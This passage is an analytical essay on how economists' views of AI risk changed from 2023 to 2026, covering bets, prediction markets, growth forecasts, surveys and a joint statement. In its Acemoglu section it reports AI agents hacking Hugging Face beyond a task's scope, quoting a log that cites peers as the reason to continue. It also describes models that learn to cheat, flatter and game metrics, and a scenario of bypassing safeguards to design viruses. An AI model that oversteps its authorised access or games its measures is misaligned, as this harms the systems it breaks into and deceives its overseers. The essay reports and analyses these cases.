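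Cowen had dismissed this kind of evidence a few weeks earlier. He wrote that long positions are easy bets, because someone who is totally wrong about AI still earns a normal return on them, whereas shorts "reveal your true soul". That's a fair criticism of index funds, but out-of-the-money calls expire worthless unless prices rise a lot, so people who buy them have risked money on their forecast, just as Cowen wants. However, they have bet only that AI will be powerful, which Cowen mostly accepts.

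There is also a more formal reply. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces part of a model from the blog Model Thinking, in which an investor divides savings between bonds, AI shares and other shares. With only one kind of share, the standard solution is

fraction of savings in shares = (μ − *r*) / (γσ²)

Here μ is the expected return on shares, *r* is now the return on bonds, and σ measures how much share returns vary. If μ is 7 percent, *r* is 2 percent, σ is 20 percent and γ is 2, the investor should hold 62.5 percent in shares. The extinction hazard affects how much the investor spends, but it doesn't appear in the formula. With γ = 1 and a time preference of 1 percent, a hazard of 5 percent a year raises yearly spending from 1 to 6 percent of savings.

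The model implies that a pessimist should spend more now, on holidays for example, but keep the same portfolio. However, it assumes that shares have the same average return and variability until the end, so it excludes the visible disasters that Cowen has in mind.

Cowen suspects that the worriers don't buy puts because deep down they don't think AI will turn out so badly. He mentioned one apparent exception, the writer Aella, whom he believed to be in effect short the market. His suspicion may be right about some people, but people don't always insure against what they fear, and plenty of homeowners who fear floods have no flood insurance. The two sides have hardly moved since 2024. Cowen would accept proof of buying puts as a sign of sincerity, but most of the people he challenges don't think their forecast gives them a reason to buy any.

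### How to bet on the end of the world

Nobody can collect on an ordinary bet that the world will end, so Caplan has the optimist pay first. When Caplan (2017) announced the bet, he had already sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky can spend the money in the meantime, and he owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, only if misaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Let *p* be the probability that the world ends in time. If money earned no interest, the bet would be fair when the expected repayment equalled the $100:

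(1 − *p*) × 200 = 100

This gives a *p* of 50 percent. But Caplan could have invested the $100 for thirteen years at a real interest rate *r*, and Yudkowsky might fail to repay even if the world survives. If *d* is the chance of that, the bet is fair when

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × 200 = 100 × (1 + *r*)^13

| Real interest rate | *p* if repayment is certain | *p* with a 20% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
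| 0% | 50% | 38% |
| 1% | 43% | 29% |
| 2% | 35% | 19% |
| 5.5% | 0% | below zero |

At a real interest rate of 2 percent and with no default, the break-even risk is 35 percent, so Yudkowsky should want the bet if he thinks the risk is higher and Caplan should want it if he thinks the risk is lower. At 7 percent, Yudkowsky should take the money even if he thinks the world is perfectly safe. A return that high is plausible, since $100 invested in American shares in January 2017 had more than doubled its buying power by the end of 2025. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

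Caplan can't remove the default risk by making Yudkowsky lock up $200 as security, because Yudkowsky would then have less to spend before the world ends instead of more. Because either man may die of something else first, they agreed that Caplan's heirs can collect and that Yudkowsky's heir must pay if the inheritance exceeds $200.

The stakes in Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan are too small to reveal much about Yudkowsky's beliefs. A hundred dollars is little to pay for publicity, and he had another motive, which he asked Caplan to mention. He hoped to use Caplan's record of never losing a public bet to save the world.

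The terms also exclude some existential catastrophes. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, even if AI rules them permanently. He also wins if a person in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world. Human survival until 2030 would be strong evidence against a forecast of near-certain doom by then, but very weak evidence against a forecast of 5 percent.

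Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced that Greg Colbourn had accepted the same deal with less time to run. Caplan paid $250 and is due $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. This is a much better test, because interest has less than four years to build up. The break-even probability is 46 percent at a real rate of 2 percent, and still above a third at 7 percent. Caplan thought pessimists should like these terms better than he did, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected in 2017.

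He also complained that he had never met a pessimist who was borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. Not borrowing would make sense for Colbourn, if he believes what the bet implies. Someone who sees a 1.1 percent chance of doom each year should treat a loan's interest rate as only about 1.1 percentage points lower than stated, which is hardly enough to justify borrowing massively.

Hanson found a way to keep interest rates out of a long bet. He and Joshua Fox disagreed about whether brain emulations or some other kind of AI would be the first to control more computing power than humans do. Fox explains in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that the loser will owe whatever $3,000 would have grown to in a fund of large American companies. A bet on extinction can't work this way, since one side has to be paid in advance.

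### Why a prediction market on extinction gives the wrong price

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents normally suggests a 20 percent chance. A market on whether Cowen would accept somebody's model could settle in the usual way. But nobody could collect on a contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct within ten years, while a bet against extinction would pay out as long as anyone survived to collect. Traders should therefore sell the extinction contract down towards zero, whether the true chance is 1 percent or 50 percent.

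In practice the price may stay higher for a reason unrelated to extinction. If savings earn 4 percent a year, a dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so nobody gains by paying more than that for "no". The price of "yes" can then stay at 32 cents as long as somebody is willing to hold it, perhaps to make a point.

Contracts on other events can have a weaker form of the same problem. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* works out that a trader who ignores the futures in which everyone is dead should pay up to

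P(*E*) × P(survival if *E* happens) / P(survival)

for a contract on event *E*. Its example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. An invasion would delay AI and so, on the post's assumptions, cut the chance of extinction that year from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. A contract worth 9 cents would then be worth just under 9.3. The post concludes that this is too small to trade on. But if the 3 percent were 30, the contract would be worth almost 13 cents, so the bias would be largest when people most needed an accurate price.

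In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposed trading an asset that would keep its value until shortly before a catastrophe. A refuge, perhaps in a mine stocked with years of food, would sell tickets for places on future dates, and a comparable resort would sell tickets for the same dates. For example, both tickets could be valid only if the United States and Russia had just broken off relations. The price of the resort ticket would indicate how likely traders thought such a break was. A rise in the refuge ticket's price relative to the resort ticket's would suggest that they expected a disaster to follow.

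This could work for a pandemic or a nuclear war. Fox pointed out that it works only if a shelter helps, people have time to reach it, and someone still honours the tickets. A misaligned AI that wanted everyone dead could presumably find people sheltering in a mine. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* treats the lack of survivors as a lesser difficulty, and argues that people are so irrational about existential risks that even a working market would do little to correct them.

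### Betting on growth instead

The easiest way round these problems is to bet on something that people will live to see. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and three others agreed to a wager on American economic growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per head in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, counting only quarters at least a year earlier. Because growth is measured from the peak, a rebound alone doesn't qualify. If output per head fell from 100 to 80 and recovered to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 19 percent but would still be below its peak.

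MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a probability of 20 percent. Nobody pays until the bet is settled, and the amounts rise with consumer prices, so interest blurs this number far less than it does in Caplan's bets. No one has locked any money away, however, and one bettor on Moll's side could owe $200,000. Winning is also worth a little less than it seems, because the money arrives when everybody is richer. If people are 15 percent richer than they would otherwise have been and γ is 2, a dollar is worth about three-quarters as much to them, and a bettor who meant to spend the winnings would need a probability of about 25 percent. (MacAskill's would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.)

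The wager had apparently grown by November. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) repeated the economist Arnold Kling's account, in which Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, twice his August stake at the same odds. Kling also listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Hanson on Moll's.

Alex Tabarrok, who writes Marginal Revolution with Cowen, is known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit". In *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he wrote that neither bettor was bullshitting and that he would side with Moll.

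If MacAskill's side wins, the result would count heavily against economists who expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet. They could still question whether AI caused the growth, because the terms don't require it, and the United States last grew this fast when it mobilised for the Second World War. If Moll's side wins, forecasts of explosive growth within seven years will have been wrong. But Yudkowsky never expected GDP to give much warning, and if AI killed everyone in 2031 after a few years of 4 percent growth, the bet would never be settled. Neither result would show whether AI systems are misaligned.

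Other growth bets allow more time. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes one that Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if world output or energy use rises more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak by 2043. Including energy use is sensible because statisticians might misjudge the value of goods that hardly existed the year before. Caplan has promised Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically for better or worse by the end of 2044. Because a boom counts as well as a collapse, the outcome could show that AI mattered a great deal without showing whether the risk proponents were right to be afraid.

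A bet on harm would address the dispute more directly. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, the LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck has offered a set of markets on deaths caused by AI, short of extinction, so that survivors could settle them. These markets would test much the same belief as Cowen's puts, without depending on how investors react. But it is hard to decide which deaths count as caused by AI. When someone asked about a pandemic that kills more than ten million people after a laboratory uses AI to design the pathogen, Scrooge McDuck had no complete answer.

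## How individual economists' views changed from 2023 to 2026

Between early 2023 and late 2026, AI went from getting a D on one of Caplan's economics exams to solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Several economists changed their minds over those years, but these changes are easy to misread because AI's capabilities, its effect on growth and the risk of extinction are separate questions. Someone could predict, without contradiction, that AI will soon outdo every mathematician, that economic growth will rise only from 2 to 2.5 percent, and that the chance of extinction is one in a thousand. More capable AI makes the first premise of the argument for catastrophe more likely to be true. Economic disruption isn't a premise of that argument, and a misaligned AI might take control before it had put many people out of work.

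### Caplan's exam

After ChatGPT got a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, that AI would not improve enough to get As on nearly all his midterms. Under the terms in *AI Bet*, by 30 January 2029 Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it like a student. Barnett wins if it gets an A− or better on five of the six, according to his *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan had won 24 bets in a row. He took this one mainly because he estimated that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise.

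Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm. That was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted to surprise and "no small dismay". He suspected that his own blog post was in the training data, but knowledgeable friends assured him that it was not. The bet covers six exams, so this one didn't settle it, but models have improved so much since GPT-4 that Caplan will almost certainly lose.

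The result should also have weakened his base rate. Suppose that nine in ten of the technologies that live up to their promise would pass such a test so early, and only one in ten of the others would. Someone who starts with a 5 percent chance that AI will deliver should then raise it to

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

Caplan could cite his own work on education as a reason not to change his view much further. He has long argued that employers value good grades mainly as a sign that a graduate is clever, diligent and willing to follow instructions, since the job rarely requires the material on the exam. An AI's A on an exam shows that it can handle the material, but not that it will work reliably from day to day and finish what it starts. The long software tasks that later models have completed are much better evidence of that.

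Caplan seems to have changed his mind about how quickly AI would improve, which concerns the first premise, but he still does not expect a catastrophe. In 2026 he bet a second time that the world would survive until 2030.

Alex Tabarrok's position is harder to determine. In September 2026, Tabarrok (2026) posted a long quotation from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, without comment, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Aaronson asks whether he would have agreed in 2006 that the news of September 2026 looked like the beginning of a singularity, and answers "yes, absolutely". He also writes that Yudkowsky was right about what the greatest challenge of our lifetimes would be. But he still sees "enormous uncertainty" about how things will turn out, so even someone who agrees with the whole quotation has mostly changed their mind about what AI can do. A month earlier, Tabarrok had sided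 with Moll, who was betting against explosive growth. The two posts are compatible if AI can be astonishing without making the economy grow much faster.

### Cowen expects better AI and slow growth

In January 2025, Tyler Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI might raise annual economic growth by about half a percentage point. He expected people to be the bottleneck, because hospitals, universities and government agencies change slowly however capable AI becomes. If growth rose from 2 to 2.5 percent a year, people would be about 16 percent richer after thirty years than they would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but far short of a singularity.

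His enthusiasm for the technology has still grown. In February 2026 he wrote a column for The Free Press about AIs that build their own code, under a headline calling this a historic breakthrough. In his 15 March column, he argued that government might be tempted to slow AI, but that America's enemies would not do the same.

Cowen made that case for going ahead in March 2023. In September 2026 the heads of three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, all called for slower progress, which makes it harder to argue that nobody in the race would ever agree to wait. Cowen can reply that no head of a Chinese company joined them. Noah Smith argued that month in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that advocates of a slowdown also need to make China "properly scared".

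Cowen gave no numerical estimate of extinction risk in 2023, so we can't tell whether his estimate has changed. It seems not to have changed much, since he still tells worried people to buy puts and still opposes slowing down. He has, however, changed his position on the first premise.

Slow institutions delay AI's benefits, but they may also offer some protection from misaligned AI. Such an AI would have to wait for permits to build factories, at least while people could still enforce them. Hacking doesn't require a permit, however, and Charles Jones's recent work is less reassuring than Cowen's on this point.

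### Jones on weak links

After publishing his models of growth and extinction, Jones wrote an overview, *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), for the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In it, he calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it could well speed up growth. The title of Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his medium-term forecast.

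He expects a delay because of what he calls weak links. A person with a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The idea can be put in a formula. Suppose software accounts for 2 percent of the economy, and let *x* be the amount of software work done, relative to today. If software and other work are poor substitutes for each other, output relative to today might be

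output = 1 / (0.02/*x* + 0.98)

| Software work, relative to today | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | +2% |
| Double | +1% |
| Half | −2% |
| One-tenth | −15% |
| One-hundredth | −66% |

Even unlimited free software makes people only 2 percent richer, because everything else still takes as long as before. If AI automated half of all work, output would double, and it would have to automate 90 percent to raise output tenfold. Growth therefore speeds up dramatically only once AI has automated most tasks.

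The bottom rows show why Jones thinks weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner. Damaging a single link can do far more harm than improving it can do good. In his example, an AI that is superhuman at software engineering and not much else would do little for growth, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The example of a virus escaping from a lab is more worrying than the example of banks failing. The formula assumes that nobody finds a way round the damage, but if the banks stopped working, people would switch to cash and paper within weeks and most would survive. The result would be a terrible recession. An escaped virus could kill people who had nothing to do with the lab, and no formula for output limits how many.

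Jones already included catastrophe in his October 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Smith, who discussed the subject with him, says that Jones used to expect the very good and very bad possibilities to arrive together but now expects the bad ones first.

In an example from Jones's earlier work, doubling lifespans was worth a 25 percent risk of extinction. If the danger comes now but the longer lives start only in twenty years, the acceptable risk drops to about 18 percent. A longer delay strengthens the case for spending the time on safety. Jones is still hopeful about the long run. In the podcast episode *Our AI Future From Abundance to Apocalypse*, he says the future could be very bright if people get through the dangerous period.

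### Noah Smith's tenfold increase

Noah Smith's change of mind has attracted the most attention. In early 2023 he wrote that large language models would not destroy the human race. He argued that they could only talk, so they would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach someone how to do it.

In early 2026, Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had overlooked that computer code is also a language. He writes that code is easier to learn than English in one respect, because a program can check whether code works. Once models could write code and run it without supervision, they could do much more than talk.

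Smith thinks a robot army is some way off, because an AI could not do without people until it controlled the mines, the chip factories and the robots themselves. He worries more about starvation, because nearly every tractor and harvester in rich countries runs on software, AI will soon write most of that software, and few human programmers may be left who could repair it if it stopped working. But he expects there to be many competing AIs, so people could probably ask another one for help.

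He most fears a person who wants to kill everyone. In his scenario, this person bypasses an AI's safeguards and has it design a hundred viruses, each far more contagious than Covid, lethal to 90 percent of those infected and slow to cause symptoms. Automated laboratories then produce the viruses.

The podcaster Liron Shapira interviewed Smith about the change soon afterwards and presented it as a tenfold rise in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. Two months earlier Smith had put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent, and he now says he might have given 1 percent at the time for the collapse of civilisation. His new figure of 10 percent covers either outcome. Shapira suggested 5 percent for a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but Smith declined to give a number. A collapse followed by recovery would not be an existential catastrophe, so his p(doom) in the usual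 sense is below 10 percent.

The way he reached the figure also should not persuade anyone else. He asked several AI models, whose estimates started at about 1.5 percent, and argued with them until the estimates reached 10 percent. Because he pressed the models to change their answers, those answers are not independent evidence. He then noticed that forecasters in a 2023 study had clustered around zero and around 10 percent, and decided that people should act as if the second group was right.

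Smith's opinion of Yudkowsky's argument has barely changed. He thinks a superintelligence would have little reason to kill people, and his estimate for that outcome is "still pretty much" where it was. He describes AI as progressing from a chatbot to a genie that grants wishes to a god, and the genie is the stage that frightens him. In his main scenario, a malicious human supplies the goal and the AI does exactly what that person wants, so the scenario doesn't require misaligned AI.

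He therefore becomes less worried when he hears that AI agents have gone off track, a conclusion that would alarm most risk proponents. He argues that an AI that doesn't always obey might also refuse to help a murderer, and that small accidents teach people to take precautions before a large one. The second reason is good if the accidents stay small. The first is weaker, because an agent that ignores instructions to get a high score hasn't shown that it would refuse an order on moral grounds.

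Whether the virus is a serious threat depends on biology, in which Smith says he is no expert. He cites a test of practical laboratory problems on which OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent in their own areas. Solving such problems is different from inventing a new virus. Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses by computer and works on AI for designing proteins, rejected Smith's scenario in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, a post quoted by Belshaw. Smith also consulted GPT-5.2 and got the answer that designers still have to test new viruses by experiment.

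The need for experiments greatly affects the odds of producing such a virus. Suppose each design has a one in twenty chance of being contagious enough, and the same chance of being deadly enough and of being slow enough to cause symptoms. If these chances are independent, one design in 8,000 has all three properties, and the chance that a batch of a hundred contains one is little more than 1 percent. If AI raised each chance to one in two, a batch would almost certainly contain several. Smith and Wilke could therefore largely settle their disagreement by finding out how well AI predicts the behaviour of a virus that nobody has yet made. Smith said that evidence of this kind would lower his estimate without changing any of his views about AI.

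His later posts fit this view. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Smith wrote that he increasingly doubted whether the speed of AI's self-improvement was the right thing to argue about. He reported evidence for both slower and faster improvement. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas had estimated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, while METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of a recent speedup in progress at Anthropic. The speed matters less to someone worried that a terrorist will use AI to do harm, since that wouldn't require a superintelligent AI.

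### Acemoglu and Gans on distorted intelligence

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, was worried in 2023 about other harms. *Power and Progress*, which he published that year with Simon Johnson, warned that companies would use AI to replace and monitor workers instead of making them more productive. His forecasts of AI's economic effect have stayed low. In June 2026 he told Fortune that AI would raise productivity by about 0.55 percent over the next decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Cowen's figure of half a percentage point a year would add up to about nine times as much over the same period.

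In an essay the following month, which Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation, Acemoglu predicted that AI would fully replace less than 5 percent of work within ten years. He pointed out that a speech-recognition program had reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997 but consumers benefited little from it for two decades. He also thought extreme fear of AI was misplaced and distracted people from how companies develop it.

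AI agents then carried out a series of break-ins. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a task. One agent noted in its log that this was outside the intended scope, then added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) argues that models learn to behave this way because of how laboratories train them. Laboratories reward a model for scoring well on something they can measure, such as finished tasks or satisfied users, and it learns to cheat and flatter because both can raise its score. Laboratories also adjust the whole model each time they train it for a new job, and he suspects this spreads bad habits from one job to others. He calls the result "distorted intelligence". He wants simpler measures that are harder to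 game, and models that are each limited to one field, such as legal work.

An independent experiment provides some evidence that harmful behavior can spread from one task to others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

This concedes more of the argument about catastrophe than it appears to, because Acemoglu accepts the second premise, that current systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He rejects the third, writing that he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". Most risk proponents would accept that sentence but ask who will ensure the better training and monitoring.

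In October, Daron Acemoglu posted a question about AI on Twitter each day, and Joshua Gans answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects the questions and answers. When Acemoglu asked whether the problem is superintelligence or distorted intelligence, Gans replied that it is both, as with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

Gans is right that one doesn't exclude the other. But Acemoglu could still be right that today's models are like a brittle house of cards, more likely to collapse the more people demand of them. If distortion makes models incompetent at long, difficult plans, it makes a takeover less likely. The Hugging Face agents are poor evidence of such incompetence, because they pursued the wrong aim with considerable skill.

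They disagree more sharply about the remedy. Gans objects that confining AI to safe fields would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a privileged few. He acknowledges that he has a start-up that such a rule might shut down. He would rather correct problems as they appear, and he is optimistic because people have learned to live with one another's distortions.

That comparison overlooks the fact that copies of one model are likely to share the same distortion. If one employee in a hundred is willing to break into a competitor's computers, the other ninety-nine may report it. In the log, however, the agent took its peers' behaviour as a reason to carry on. Mistakes can also be corrected afterwards only if they are small enough to survive. Acemoglu's own model with Lensman points to the compromise of starting to use AI in fields where errors do little damage.

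Gans is still optimistic, but for a different reason. In his 2018 paper, he argued against the third premise. In 2026, he accepted that the risks are there "for sure" but relied on people to manage them, which is an argument against the fourth premise.

### Why Hanson has not moved

Hanson's position has changed the least. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and could use the money for something else in the meantime. In 2023 he argued that much of the fear of AI was really fear of change.

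Hanson has since given more attention to what happens without AI. In a post on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, he asks readers to imagine that humanity somehow prevents forever any AI that might take control. He says falling birth rates and the cultural changes behind them are a recent focus of his work. He expects a shrinking population to innovate less, so a future without AI looks worse to him than it does to most people who fear AI. This is a reason against stopping AI, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. His latest bet, on Moll's side against explosive growth, shows that he doesn't expect a sudden economic change by 2033.

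Hanson still disputes the third premise, and the close race between several AI companies gives him reason to. But part of his 2019 argument for waiting no longer applies. Money invested then at 5 percent a year would now pay for about 40 percent more research, and researchers can study real agents that cheat, which they could only imagine in 2019. Someone whom Hanson persuaded to wait until more was known could reasonably decide to start now.

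## What surveys and joint statements of economists show

Cowen, Hanson, Caplan and Smith write about AI because they have strong opinions about it, so they are a poor guide to what economists in general think. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. It put the same questions to 52 people who work on AI in companies or think tanks, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

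The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed it, or 3 percent. The invitations went to every winner of the Nobel prize in economics and many other famous economists, but just two of the final 69 came from that group. The rest work on AI, growth or technology. They were younger and more often European than the economists invited, and had published less in the top journals. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and region, which made little difference, but no weighting can correct for the interest in AI that leads someone to spend a working day on the survey.

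### Faster AI and ordinary growth

The survey described three levels AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the software jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. In software, AI has already reached about the level in the slow scenario.

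Each respondent then forecast American economic growth, first overall and then for each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts of yearly growth.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
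| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The groups almost agree about the next few years. They differ more about 2050 if progress is rapid. In that case, no group's median comes near the 10 percent growth in Jones's examples or the 30 percent in Growiec and Prettner's, though a quarter of the AI experts forecast 10 percent or more.

The economists explained their low figures by pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants. Some argued from base rates, doubting that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Karger and colleagues suspect that their survey may have encouraged this reasoning by displaying the historical data prominently.

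They also tested whether economists disagree mainly about AI or about economics. In the forecasts of growth up to 2030, 84 percent of the total variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which level AI would reach. The scenarios are broad, so two economists who both chose "rapid" may have imagined quite different levels of AI. Still, Cowen fits the pattern, since he has become much more impressed by AI without expecting much more growth from it.

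A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main study, but still expected growth of 2.5 percent up to 2030.

### What a growth forecast says about extinction

Several economists brought up catastrophe unprompted when they explained their forecasts. One worried that AI "could advance faster than control and governance mechanisms", and that a large war or biological attack might then destroy most of civilisation, "thus reducing GDP growth to 0". (Zero growth would leave output unchanged, whereas a total loss of output would be growth of minus 100 percent.) The Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists existential risk with war and social collapse among the extreme outcomes that some economists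 had in mind, but does not report how many mentioned existential risk or how likely they thought it was.

A median forecast can hide such a risk. Suppose an economist expects growth of 3.5 percent if humanity survives, with an 80 percent chance that it will be between 0.5 and 6.5 percent. If the economist also sees a 5 percent chance of extinction, and counts that as a total loss of output, the median drops only to about 3.35 percent. The bottom of the range falls from 0.5 to −0.3 percent, which looks like a mild recession.

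A larger risk would show up in the low end of the forecasts, because respondents also gave a growth rate that they thought actual growth had only a 10 percent chance of falling below. Anyone who put the chance of extinction above 10 percent should have given a catastrophic figure there. For 2045–49 under rapid progress, the median economist gave 1 percent, and about three-quarters gave zero or more. Taken literally, these answers imply that most of the economists put the chance of extinction by then at no more than 10 percent, even if AI advances rapidly. But that inference is shaky, because many respondents may have assumed that someone would still be publishing growth figures, which rules out extinction.

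### The statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, published a statement called "We Must Act Now" (reproduced in Lichtenberg 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They saw risks "including large-scale job displacement" and opportunities such as much higher living standards. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI, and to build the incentives, guardrails and institutions that would steer it towards complementing people.

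The statement is about jobs and living standards. It doesn't mention extinction, misaligned AI or loss of control, and it uses "powerful" to describe what AI can do, not who will hold power. The word "including" leaves room for other risks, so a signatory could have a p(doom) of 50 percent or of zero. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 named only one risk from AI, extinction.

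The July wording is also easy for a sceptic to accept, since somebody who sees only a 5 percent chance of a transformation can agree that it "could" happen. Daron Acemoglu signed, although he had forecast that AI would raise productivity by only about half a percent in a decade. Cowen signed too, although he had criticised the 2023 statement for lacking policy recommendations, and this one proposes no specific policies either.

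Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who helped organise the statement, compared the situation to driving in fog. Even the effect on jobs, where economists have plenty of data, is hard to determine. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who did not sign the statement, had compared five ways of measuring how exposed a job is to AI. The results differed most for jobs that people often assume are in danger, such as telemarketer, tax preparer and writer.

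The statement shows that many prominent economists now take transformative AI seriously enough to say so in public, but not what share of the profession agrees, because nobody counted the economists who read it and declined to sign.

### The expert panel on mass death

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answered the shorter growth survey, consists of computer scientists, economists, and people from AI companies and policy institutes who answer questions every month. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, they were asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for slow and rapid progress, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall figures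 for 2030 and 2050.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | |

The median expert estimates a 15 percent chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, so AI would then be the main danger of the century.

The overall figures are close to a weighted average that gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, as the panel's median expert did in February, and treats everything else as slow progress. For 2050, that average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8 percent. An expert who became certain of rapid progress would therefore raise their estimate for 2050 from about 2 percent to 5 percent, and their estimate for the end of the century to 10 percent. Alexander gives a 20 percent chance to a much worse outcome, so disagreement about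 how fast AI will improve can't explain the whole gap between the panel and the risk proponents.

Human extinction within five years would count as a catastrophe under this definition, so the figures are roughly an upper limit on the panel's estimate of extinction risk. The panel's estimate of existential risk could be higher, because existential risk also includes outcomes that the definition leaves out, such as a permanent AI dictatorship that killed nobody.

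The forecasters also estimated the chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent and the public at 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters also thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. The median expert thinks a disaster that could serve as a warning is about thirty times as likely by 2050 as a global catastrophe. Some forecasters expected such warnings to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which is an argument against the fourth premise, that nobody stops the AI.

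The panel includes economists, but the published summary doesn't separate their answers on catastrophe from those of the other experts. In February, 54 of the 231 experts, or 23 percent, were economists. The panel's median of 2 percent is very weak evidence of what they think, because even if they had all answered zero, or all answered 50 percent, the median would have stayed within roughly the middle third of the other experts' answers.

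### Harford on made-up numbers

The economist and journalist Tim Harford doubts that such numbers are worth collecting. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, October 2026) discusses a tweet in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. If thinking through the possibilities is too hard, Harford jokes, "why not just make up a number". He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

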